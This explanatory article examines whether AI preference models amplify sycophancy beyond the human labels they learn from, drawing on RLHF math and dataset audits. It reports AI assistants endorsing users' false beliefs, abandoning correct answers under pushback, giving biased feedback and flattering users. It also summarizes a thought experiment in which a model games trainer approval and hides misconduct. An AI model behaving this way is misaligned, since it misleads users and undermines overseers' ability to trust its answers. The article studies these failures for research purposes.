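# Whether AI preference models amplify sycophancy beyond the human labels they learned from

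## Preference models, human labels and sycophancy

A preference model, often called a reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like that response compared with others to the same prompt. Companies that build AI assistants use it as a stand-in for human judges because training an assistant requires far more judgments than people could provide.

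Preference models stand in for human raters and can pick up their faults. People sometimes choose a response that agrees with them or flatters them over a correct one, and preference models sometimes give such responses the higher score. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to favor agreement or flattery over accuracy sycophancy.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

To build an assistant, developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then train it further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning). In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe a third stage, preference alignment, as part of the same near-standard pipeline. Preference models are used in this third stage, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback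 (RLHF).

For example, a user might write that people use only ten percent of their brains and ask how to unlock the rest. The assistant in training, which researchers call the policy, produces two responses. Response A accepts the premise and lists exercises. Response B explains that the ten percent figure is a myth and suggests ways to improve concentration. A person reads both and picks one, and that recorded choice is a human label.

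Who does the labeling depends on the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares several public collections. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. For Chatbot Arena, users of an open website voted between two answers. Someone who holds the ten percent belief may well judge A and B differently from a paid worker playing the part, so "what humans prefer" depends on which humans were asked and what instructions they were given.

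Developers then fit the preference model to many such choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model until the chosen response in each pair tends to score above the rejected one. The method is attractive because people only have to say which of two answers they like better, without writing a formula for a good answer.

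No person reads the new responses in the next step. The policy responds to fresh prompts, the preference model scores the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats this as a trade-off with one adjustable setting, which fixes how hard training pushes toward high scores. For the user with the brain myth, the outcome now depends on whether the preference model scores A above B.

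Some developers skip the separate scoring model. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The policy can still learn any bias in the human labels, but there is no separate scoring model to add to it.

### From choices to scores

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the form that preference models use, the probability that response A beats response B is

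P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

The function on the right is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preference model gives A, the response that goes along with the brain myth, a score of 1.3 and gives B a score of 1.1, the gap d is 0.2. Since e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, the probability is 1/1.82, or about 0.55. The model therefore predicts that about 55 people in 100 would choose the agreeable answer. A gap of 0 would mean 50 in 100, a gap of 1 would mean 73, and a gap of 2 would mean 88. Scores of 101.3 and 101.1 would also give 55, because the formula uses only the difference.

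The score gap is the log-odds of the choice. For example, a 55 to 45 split gives odds of about 1.22 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.2, so the corresponding score gap is 0.2. A preference model's scores and a group of people's votes can therefore be compared on the same scale.

Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the average penalty across pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A 0.2 higher than B, the penalty is 0.60 if the person chose A and 0.80 if they chose B. If 100 people judged this pair and 55 chose A, the average penalty would be lowest at a gap of 0.2, where the model gives A a probability of about 55%.

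Real datasets often have only one label per pair of responses, so the preference model has to estimate the gap between the two from similar pairs. It also gives each response a single score, even though responses can differ in warmth and length as well as truth, and the label does not record which difference influenced the person's choice. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right.

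### Best-of-N, prompted judges and AI feedback

A preference model can steer responses through best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N makes the selection stronger. Researchers like the method because it shows what a preference model favors without further training of the policy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) drew 32 responses per prompt and measured how sycophancy changed as the preference model picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32.

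A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, in place of a preference model, if it is given written instructions for comparing two responses. This is called a prompted judge. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions that tells the judge to be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, avoid favoring longer answers, and choose A, B or a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in a small training experiment that a grading guide that stresses empathy or supportiveness can end up giving credit for agreement.

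AI feedback means training on comparisons or scores from an AI system instead of from people. It is often used alongside human labels. According to Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the preference model behind the company's 2023 assistant Claude 2 learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments. So even a preference model trained on plenty of human data may not reflect only human preferences.

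### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" goes back to ancient Athens, where it came to describe using false accusations for personal advantage. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace this history and point out that the term assumes a motive. With a language model, it can only safely describe a pattern in the responses. They also make the fair criticism that researchers had been measuring this pattern without checking whether people perceive it as sycophantic.

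Definitions of sycophancy vary in breadth. Sharma and colleagues use the word for models that seek human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira and colleagues need a definition they can put into equations, so they count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The broader sense includes endorsing, flattering or deferring to the user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else, and these behaviors do not always occur together.

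The clearest form of sycophancy is endorsing a user's false belief. Sharma and colleagues first checked that each assistant could say who wrote certain famous poems, then asked it to analyze those poems under the wrong poet's name. When the user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant discussed it as Plath's. The belief can also be implicit. A user who asks why experts keep lying about climate change implies that they are lying, and a response that explains why they lie endorses that belief.

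Caving happens after the model has answered. In another example from the study, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistant apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3, the worst of the five assistants tested, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These assistants date from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

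Feedback is biased when an assistant's comments on a piece of work depend on whether the user says they wrote it or like it. Sharma and colleagues had assistants comment on the same argument, poem or mathematical solution with and without a remark such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this". The comments were warmer when the user liked the work or said they had written it, and colder when the user disliked it or said they hadn't written it.

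Flattery is praise beyond what a person or thing deserves, such as when an assistant calls a competent but ordinary cover letter one of the best it has seen. It is hard to score because the response may contain no factual error. One-sided accounts of a quarrel pose a related difficulty, which Yang and colleagues address with a test by Cheng and colleagues. The test takes posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and retells each one from the other party's point of view. A model that clears the narrator in both versions has sided with whoever was telling the story.

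Users are very often right, which makes sycophancy harder to identify. When a user objects to a wrong answer, the model should correct it, and "You're right, I apologize" is the best reply. Yang and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, SycEval, call yielding "progressive" when the model moves to the correct answer and "regressive" when it abandons one, and they count only the regressive kind as clearly an error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Their automated grader first classifies the user's claim, with separate labels for claims that are contested, rest on religion or values, or report an experience nobody else can check. It then classifies the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement with a valid claim passes, while a blunt challenge to one counts as a different fault, unwarranted pushback. On 299 examples,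 the grader matched the majority verdict of three human raters 92% of the time.

If users are right in most of the training pairs, the agreeing response will often deserve to be preferred, and a preference model that learns to score agreement highly has learned a real pattern in its data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the model may then also favor agreement when the user's claim is false.

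### Where the worry came from

Concern about sycophancy predates the AI assistants that made it familiar. In September 2021, Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compared training a powerful model by rating what it does to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run an inherited trillion-dollar company. The child has no references and can use only the tests a child can devise. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who do whatever makes the child happy in the short run, and some are schemers with plans of their own. Cotra's sycophant model pursues its trainers' approval very literally. As a financial adviser, for example, it might put customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns look wonderful. Catching the model and marking it down might only teach it to conceal such behavior better.

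Cotra was writing about systems much more capable than those of the time. Her argument also holds when the preference model is accurate, because a perfect copy of the eight-year-old's judgment would still lead to hiring the sycophant.

Ethan Perez and colleagues supplied an early measurement in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Their test opens with a user who gives a short biography and some views on politics, philosophy or research on language processing, and then asks a question with two possible answers. The score is how often the model takes the user's side. Later papers describe the outcome differently. In the account of Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, large pretrained models already agreed with the user and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Batzner and colleagues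 credit the same work with introducing sycophancy as a bias that results from RLHF. The two can be squared, more or less, if one keeps the measurement apart from the explanation. Sharma and colleagues treat the role of human preferences as a hypothesis that Cotra and Perez and colleagues had put forward, and they set out to test it. (Perez and colleagues also examined preference models, which tended to favor the user's view too.)

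Later evidence casts more doubt on this explanation. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after every training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao and colleagues found that different kinds of sycophancy appeared at different stages. Every pretrained model they tested deferred to a claim in the prompt, but giving up an answer in response to an objection with no supporting argument was largely absent until later stages.

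A sycophantic assistant is weak evidence of a sycophantic preference model, because the assistant may have been sycophantic before the preference model was used to train it. The preference model may still be partly responsible, since, as Sharma and colleagues argue, one that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out. To find out whether a preference model adds to the bias of the people who supplied its labels, one has to compare its scores directly with their choices. Suppose 55 people in 100 pick the answer that goes along with the brain myth. A preference model that scores this answer 0.2 higher than the alternative predicts about 55 in 100 and has copied their bias, while one that scores it 0.6 higher predicts about 65 in 100 and has amplified it.

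## What it means for a preference model to amplify its labels

In the brain-myth example, a preference model amplifies its labels if it favors the endorsing response more than people do. Researchers also use the word "amplify" more loosely, and discussions of sycophancy often run four claims together:

- A preference model sometimes scores a sycophantic response above a better one.
- A preference model favors sycophantic responses more than its human labelers do on the same pairs.
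- A policy becomes more sycophantic when developers train it against the preference model.
- The effect grows over generations, as models from one round help to label the data for the next.

These claims need different evidence, and proving one does not prove the next. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark of how well models resist user pressure, blurs them in its literature review. It summarizes Sharma and colleagues as finding that preference models upweight agreement, that optimization amplifies this tendency, and that sycophantic replies are preferred in nearly half of hard cases. Sharma and colleagues were more careful, reporting that harder optimization raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others, and that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one.

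Evidence that preference models sometimes favor sycophancy is easy to find. For example, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality preference models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. But a model could have learned such a bias from its raters, so its scores alone don't show whether it amplified the bias. Suppose a preference model scores the endorsing response higher on 30 of 100 pairs like the brain-myth one. The model is less sycophantic than its raters if they chose the endorsing response on 40 of those pairs, and more sycophantic if they chose it on 20.

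A preference model can also be more sycophantic than its raters while still favoring corrections. If 20% of raters choose the endorsing response and the model predicts 30%, it has amplified their bias, even though it scores the correction higher.

A policy can become more sycophantic even if the preference model reproduces human preferences perfectly. If the model correctly scores A 0.2 above B, best-of-N sampling picks A over B every time both appear, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result for length from Eisenstein and colleagues, in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer responses in the preference data.

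The baseline matters too. Yang and colleagues measured how often the open model OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate was 78% for the pretrained model, 61% after supervised fine-tuning and 64% after preference training. So preference training raised sycophancy compared with the previous stage, but the result was still below where the model had started. (OLMo 3's developers used Direct Preference Optimization, so no separate preference model was involved.)

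A single increase isn't enough to show growth over generations. If one round of training raises the share of endorsing choices from 55% to 65% and later rounds leave it there, the effect is real but doesn't compound.

### From people's choices to a score gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how a bias in human labels reaches the scores. They start with a prompt that contains a false belief and sort the possible responses into those that endorse it and those that correct it. A mixed pair has one of each. For each mixed pair, some share p of people would choose the endorsing response, and the log-odds of that choice are ln(p / (1 − p)). The average of these log-odds is the mixed-pair bias statistic, which measures the tilt of the human labels toward endorsement:

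tilt = average over mixed pairs of ln(p / (1 − p))

Each pair counts in proportion to how often the policy would produce it before preference training. Suppose the policy produces three mixed pairs equally often, and people choose the endorsing response 55%, 60% and 40% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20, 0.41 and −0.41, and the tilt is the average of these, about 0.07.

The corresponding quantity for the preference model is the mean reward gap, the average score of the endorsing responses minus the average score of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that if people's choices follow the formula the preference model uses, such as Bradley-Terry, the learned gap is positive exactly when the tilt is positive. Their proof establishes the stronger result that the two are equal.

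This happens because the training penalty is lowest when the model predicts the share of people who actually choose each response. If some set of scores matches these shares on every pair, any set that predicts different shares has a higher penalty. The best scores then reproduce the log-odds of people's choices on each mixed pair, and averaging those log-odds gives the tilt.

An ideal learner copies the bias in its labels without adding to it. The amplification in the title of Shapira and colleagues' paper happens later, when developers optimize a policy against the preference model's scores. Their Theorems 1 to 3 cover this step.

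This result depends on two idealizations. The learner has unlimited data, so it can learn exactly what share of people would choose each response. Its score function is also unrestricted, so it can give any response any score, whereas a real preference model computes scores with a neural network of limited size. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but they also suggest, based on their analysis, that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and not from a failure of reward modeling. That seems too strong, since they assume that reward modeling succeeds.

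Their statistic can show a negative tilt even when people choose the endorsing response most of the time. Suppose nine in ten endorsing responses are sensible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 2% of the time. Endorsement then wins about 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the sensible responses and −3.89 for the absurd one, so the weighted average is about −0.02. A faithful preference model would therefore give endorsing responses a slightly lower average score than corrections, even though they win most comparisons.

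Theorem 5 covers preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot fit exactly. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the share of people who choose the endorsing response and the share the model predicts. Suppose also that all these shares lie between some small number δ and 1 − δ, so that no choice is close to unanimous. Then

mean reward gap ≥ tilt − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If all the shares lie between 10% and 90%, δ is 0.1 and the model's error is multiplied by about 11. With an average error of one percentage point, a tilt of 0.2 guarantees a gap of at least about 0.09. With an average error of two points, the amount to subtract is 0.22, which is more than the tilt, so no gap is guaranteed. The multiplier is large because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, where a small error in the predicted share means a large error in the score gap.

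Shapira and colleagues wanted to know when a bias in the labels must show up in the scores, so they stated only a minimum for the gap. The lemma behind their theorem also gives a maximum. With a tilt of 0.2 and an error of two points, it allows a gap from −0.02 to 0.42. The gap would approach either end only if the errors fell on the most lopsided pairs. Still, the lemma allows a preference model to be noticeably more sycophantic than its labels.

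### Why real preference models depart from the ideal

One reason a preference model might amplify its labels is that it can rely on shortcut features, which are easy to detect and tend to accompany good responses without making them good. Agreement may be one of these features. Anyone can see that response A agrees with the user, but recognizing that it is wrong takes some knowledge of the brain. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments on classifiers trained to identify a class in data where group membership was also recognizable. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class. By analogy, a preference model might exaggerate agreement when agreement is easier to recognize than truth.

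Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a pattern that fits this account. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature stood out: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. On average across the five, the feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the preference model's. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference models may have turned these moderate leanings into a general rule. The average doesn't describe every feature, though, and for sycophancy the preference models' rate was similar to people's.

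Limited data can also make score gaps too wide. Suppose a dataset has a single label for the brain-myth pair, and the person chose A. The penalty for that label falls from 0.60 at a gap of 0.2 to 0.13 at a gap of 2, and keeps falling as the gap grows. Only labels on similar pairs, where some people chose the correction, limit the gap. A large model with few labels can memorize individual choices and become overconfident. Hall and colleagues found that bias amplification varied with model capacity, overconfidence and the amount of training data.

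There is some direct evidence that preference models are overconfident. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found similar score gaps on pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they disagreed, even for models trained on every annotator's label. But overconfidence alone would exaggerate preferences in both directions, turning a 55% preference for the sycophantic response into 65% and a 45% preference into 35%. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on which kind of pair is more common.

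Another problem is misspecification, meaning that people's choices don't have the form the model assumes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the usual approach assumes every response has one fixed value and that annotators' choices vary because of random individual bias. This poorly describes a group in which some people believe the brain myth and others don't.

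*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This can favor a response that most people reject in a direct comparison. For example, suppose response A endorses the brain myth, B corrects it, and C endorses it clumsily. The 45% of raters who believe the myth rank them A, C, B, and the other 55% rank them B, A, C. A then has the highest Borda count, although 55% of raters prefer B to A.

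In this example, 55% of people prefer B to A. But everyone prefers A to C, while only 55% prefer B to C, so A's Borda count is 0.725 and B's is 0.55. A Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data, and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, would score A about 0.53 above B. It would predict that 63% of people choose A over B, when only 45% do. If C were a clumsy correction instead, B would gain the advantage. The choice of responses in the comparison data can therefore affect how sycophantic the scores are.

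Shapira and colleagues give another example, with two endorsing responses and two corrections. One endorsement beats one correction 98% of the time, that correction beats the other correction 94% of the time, and the other correction beats the endorsement 64% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle because it gives each response a single score. People's choices tilt toward endorsement by about 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are about 0.07 lower on average for the endorsing responses than for the corrections. Misspecification can thus hide a bias or even reverse it.

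A preference model can inherit biases from the pretrained language model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained preference models from two starting points, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They then had each model score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships relatively higher. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through.

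Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to reduce the difference between models based on Llama and Gemma, and even then both still differed from models based on a third family, Qwen. They didn't test sycophancy, but Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt. A preference model could therefore plausibly start with a tendency to favor agreement that its human labels only partly correct.

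### The arithmetic of hard and soft labels

Developers can also use a preference model to label new comparisons, and the form of the labels then makes a large difference. A soft label records the probability that each response wins, such as 55% for A, while a hard label records only the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes how to convert soft labels to hard ones with a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a prediction of 55% for A becomes a win for A.

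Suppose a preference model has copied people's choices perfectly and then labels some mixed pairs. The table gives the share of labels that favor the endorsing response.

| People's choices | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 55% choose endorsement on every pair | 55% | 100% |
| 45% choose endorsement on every pair | 45% | 0% |
| 60% choose it on 60 pairs, 40% on the other 40 | 52% | 60% |

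In the last row, people choose the endorsing response on 36 of the first 60 pairs and 16 of the other 40, or 52 in 100 overall. With a threshold, the model chooses it on all of the first 60 and none of the other 40. Thresholding makes even a small majority unanimous, whichever response it favors. When the majority favors correction, this removes the sycophancy in the labels altogether.

Real preference data probably looks more like the last row than the first two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded from three datasets that the pressure toward agreement is localized, and that its size and direction depend on factors such as the validity of the user's claim, the subject, and how the annotators worked. Hard labels would strengthen the pressure in whichever direction it already runs, toward agreement or against it.

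The model's ability to tell these situations apart also matters. If it cannot distinguish the 60 pairs from the 40 and predicts 52% for all of them, the hard labels favor endorsement 100% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that can. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) makes a related point about classifiers. When the data separates two classes poorly, even the best possible classifier can predict one class nearly always, although the classes are almost equally common.

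*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) compares the two kinds of label in a thought experiment with an ideal labeler that knows the true probabilities. A model trained on this labeler's soft labels learns the right probabilities, unlike one trained on its hard labels. Hard labels can still be better if the aim is only to pick the right class. If 45% of people choose the endorsing response, a model trained on hard labels learns to choose the correction every time, which most developers would welcome.

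Human choices are also hard labels, but many of them together preserve the split in opinion. If 100 people each label one brain-myth pair, and 55% of people favor the response that endorses the myth, that response will get about 55 of the labels, and a new preference model can recover the 55% from them. A thresholded model instead gives the same label all 100 times. Developers can avoid this by drawing each label at random, so that A wins 55% of the time when the model predicts 55%, but each label then carries less information. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) points out that it takes several hard labels to express what one soft label contains, and recording 55% exactly takes at least 20.

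According to *Diverging Preferences*, majority voting is the standard way to combine several annotators' labels. If each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the response that endorses the user's view, a majority vote of three raters will choose it 57% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 will choose it about 84% of the time. Voting can therefore exaggerate the raters' preference before any model is trained on the labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes keeping the vote shares as soft labels instead, which only works where several people have judged the same pair. The four public datasets in that study had roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each.

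### Why skew rates are hard to compare

A skew rate is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the response with an unwanted feature, such as flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate it for a preference model by counting every pair where that response has the higher score. For people, they take the majority of three judgments per pair. Even a slight preference therefore always decides the model's choice, whereas the majority of three human judgments can still go against a slight preference that people hold on average.

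A preference model can appear to amplify sycophancy even when it reproduces people's probabilities exactly. In the mixture of 60 pairs at 60% and 40 pairs at 40%, individual people choose the endorsing response 52% of the time and panels of three choose it 53% of the time. A faithful model scores the endorsing response higher in 60 of the 100 pairs, so its skew rate is 60%, seven points above the panels' rate. If people instead chose the endorsing response 45% of the time on every pair, the panels' rate would be 43% and the same model's would be 0%, so the model would appear free of sycophancy.

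Skew rates can also miss amplification. Suppose a preference model doubles every score gap in the mixture. It then predicts a 69% chance of endorsement where people choose it 60% of the time, and 31% where they choose it 40%. Its tilt is 0.16, twice the human tilt of 0.08, but the skew rate is still 60% because no gap has changed sign.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model's choice differs from the human majority. A faithful model would have a rate of about 35% on the mixture, because a panel of three often goes against the more popular choice. The measured rate averaged 39% across all five features. Some of that disagreement may come from evenly split opinion rather than model error, but three judgments per pair are too few to tell how much.

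It would be fairer to compare the model's average predicted probability with the share of individual people who chose each response. In the mixture, both figures would be 52% for a faithful model, and the model that doubles every gap would predict 54%. Detecting a difference that small would take several thousand human judgments, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues had 100 pairs per feature. Comparing tilts makes the doubling easier to see but requires a good estimate of how people split on each pair. It also requires scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, which some preference models don't produce because developers train them to match annotators' ratings from 1 to 5. Prompted judges often return only a winner, so researchers would have to prompt them for a probability or repeat the same prompt many times.

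## How much human labels favor agreement

In the public datasets that researchers have audited, people usually have a modest bias toward agreement. When one response agrees with the user more than the other does, people pick it between 50% and 60% of the time. The rate depends a lot on who is choosing and what the user has claimed.

### The regression on Anthropic's helpfulness data

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. For two of the features, GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. GPT-4 could also call a tie, so each feature had a value of +1, −1 or 0.

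They then used Bayesian logistic regression to predict people's choices from the features:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is the value of a feature and α is its effect. The formula is Bradley-Terry with the score gap written as a sum of feature effects. The regression is Bayesian because it first assumes that each effect is probably near zero, then moves the estimate away from zero only as far as the data support. On held-out pairs, it predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A preference model with 52 billion parameters reached about 72% on the same kind of data, so the features capture most of what a large model can learn from these labels.

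No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data, each leaving out a sixth of it, and again with individual features hidden. Matching the user's views remained among the strongest predictors, though in some runs an authoritative tone predicted choices better.

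A 56% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0.24, which is the regression's estimate of the effect of agreement when truthfulness is held equal. In a mixed pair, the agreeing response is also the less truthful one. If agreement added 0.24 to a response's log-odds and truthfulness added 0.15 (an invented figure), the agreeing response would lead by only 0.09, and about 52% of people would choose it.

The agreement feature also counts agreement with users who are right. Because users are often right and GPT-4 sometimes misjudges truthfulness, the regression may attribute to agreement some of the preference that was due to truthfulness. The study shows that these labels favor agreement, but not how often they favor agreement with users who are wrong.

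### Newer audits of preference data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two cases with the grader described earlier, which scores how validating a response is and flags agreement that the user's claim doesn't warrant. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. They kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim, and split the four-way choices into pairs to compare the datasets.

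In HH-RLHF, people chose the more validating response in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gaps for unwarranted agreement with a claim were smaller, at 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points.

Those last figures are small partly because the two responses rarely differed in this respect. In about 85% of HH-RLHF pairs, both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did, so those pairs can't show whether people prefer such agreement. The table leaves out these ties, using the percentages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, to give a better idea of how people choose when the responses do differ.

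| Dataset | Who chose | More validating response won | Response with unwarranted agreement won | Response with unwarranted pushback won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the request | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | 50% | 39% |

The fourth column comes closest to measuring a human tilt on mixed pairs. In log-odds, the tilt is about 0.32 for HH-RLHF, 0.21 for Chatbot Arena and 0.02 for Community Alignment. These are rough estimates, since they pool very different pairs and the responses also differ in length, style and quality. Random mistakes by the grader would pull the underlying percentages toward 50%, and the grader's judgments are noisy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried two other language models as graders, any two of the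 three agreed on which response was more validating, or that the pair was a tie, only 54% to 61% of the time. Still, with each of the three graders, people leaned toward the more validating response in every dataset.

The last column matters for interpreting the others. About three times in four, Chatbot Arena voters rejected a response that challenged a valid claim, so some of what looks like a taste for flattery is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

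Preferences also differed widely by kind of claim and by dataset, which the averages don't show. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating response by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment annotators favored the less validating response by 2.3 points. At higher stakes, the preference for validation was larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points, up from 7.8) and smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9, down from 12.5).

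Community Alignment's labels don't consistently disfavor sycophancy either. Its American annotators favored the more validating response by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was invalid, but disfavored it by 14.2 points when the user made a contested claim about their own character or abilities. These results come from 375 and 267 pairs, respectively, so they could easily change with more data.

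*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined requests for personal advice, where unwarranted agreement is harder to detect because there is often no claim to check. It defines sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image more than is warranted. GPT-4o marked four such behaviors in the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem, the behavior closest to endorsing a false belief.

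One of that study's three datasets, UltraFeedback, uses preferences supplied by AI instead of people, though it contributed only 99 of the requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a later version of the study found social sycophancy more common in preferred responses in all four of its datasets, but with small differences.

### Why raters might favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two explanations. A rater may find the agreeing response more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same belief and pick the response that confirms it.

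There is good experimental evidence that people rate affirmation highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each participant saw an AI response that either affirmed the narrator's behavior or sided with the Reddit verdict, and rated it from the narrator's point of view. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant set up either to affirm them or not to.

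Participants in both experiments rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality. On the seven-point scale, the estimated effect was 0.64 points for the hypothetical quarrel and 0.46 points for the live chats about participants' own quarrels. The confidence interval for the live chats implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, assuming equal groups. For comparison with the preference data, this means a randomly chosen rating of the affirming assistant would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other one about 59% of the time.

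That is close to the figures in the table, but each participant rated only one kind of assistant, so the ratings aren't direct comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Someone labeling two responses side by side might notice this omission, which someone who sees only the affirming response could miss.

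People don't seem to like every kind of sycophancy equally. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating AI responses, developed over four studies, that divides sycophancy into three facets. Higher scores for excitement went with more positive perceptions of the AI, but higher scores for obsequiousness did not. Labelers might therefore favor enthusiastic responses and still mark down obsequious ones.

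If the second explanation, a shared belief, is right, labels should favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Suppose a quarter of people believe the brain myth. Believers choose the response that endorses it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If a random person labels the pair, the endorsing response wins 50% of the time, because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If the labeler is the person who wrote the prompt, and they wrote it because they believe the myth, it wins 80% of the time. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39 even though no one's opinion has changed.

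Shapira and colleagues call the second arrangement author-coupled labeling. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic preference models and policies than independent labeling, in which the labelers didn't write the prompts. Independent labeling would only reduce the problem, since it doesn't address the first explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers sometimes chose convincing responses that endorsed misconceptions, though the misconceptions weren't presented as the crowdworkers' own.

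The conjecture seems plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test it. They scored responses with existing preference models, so their experiments can't show how different labelers would have changed the tilt.

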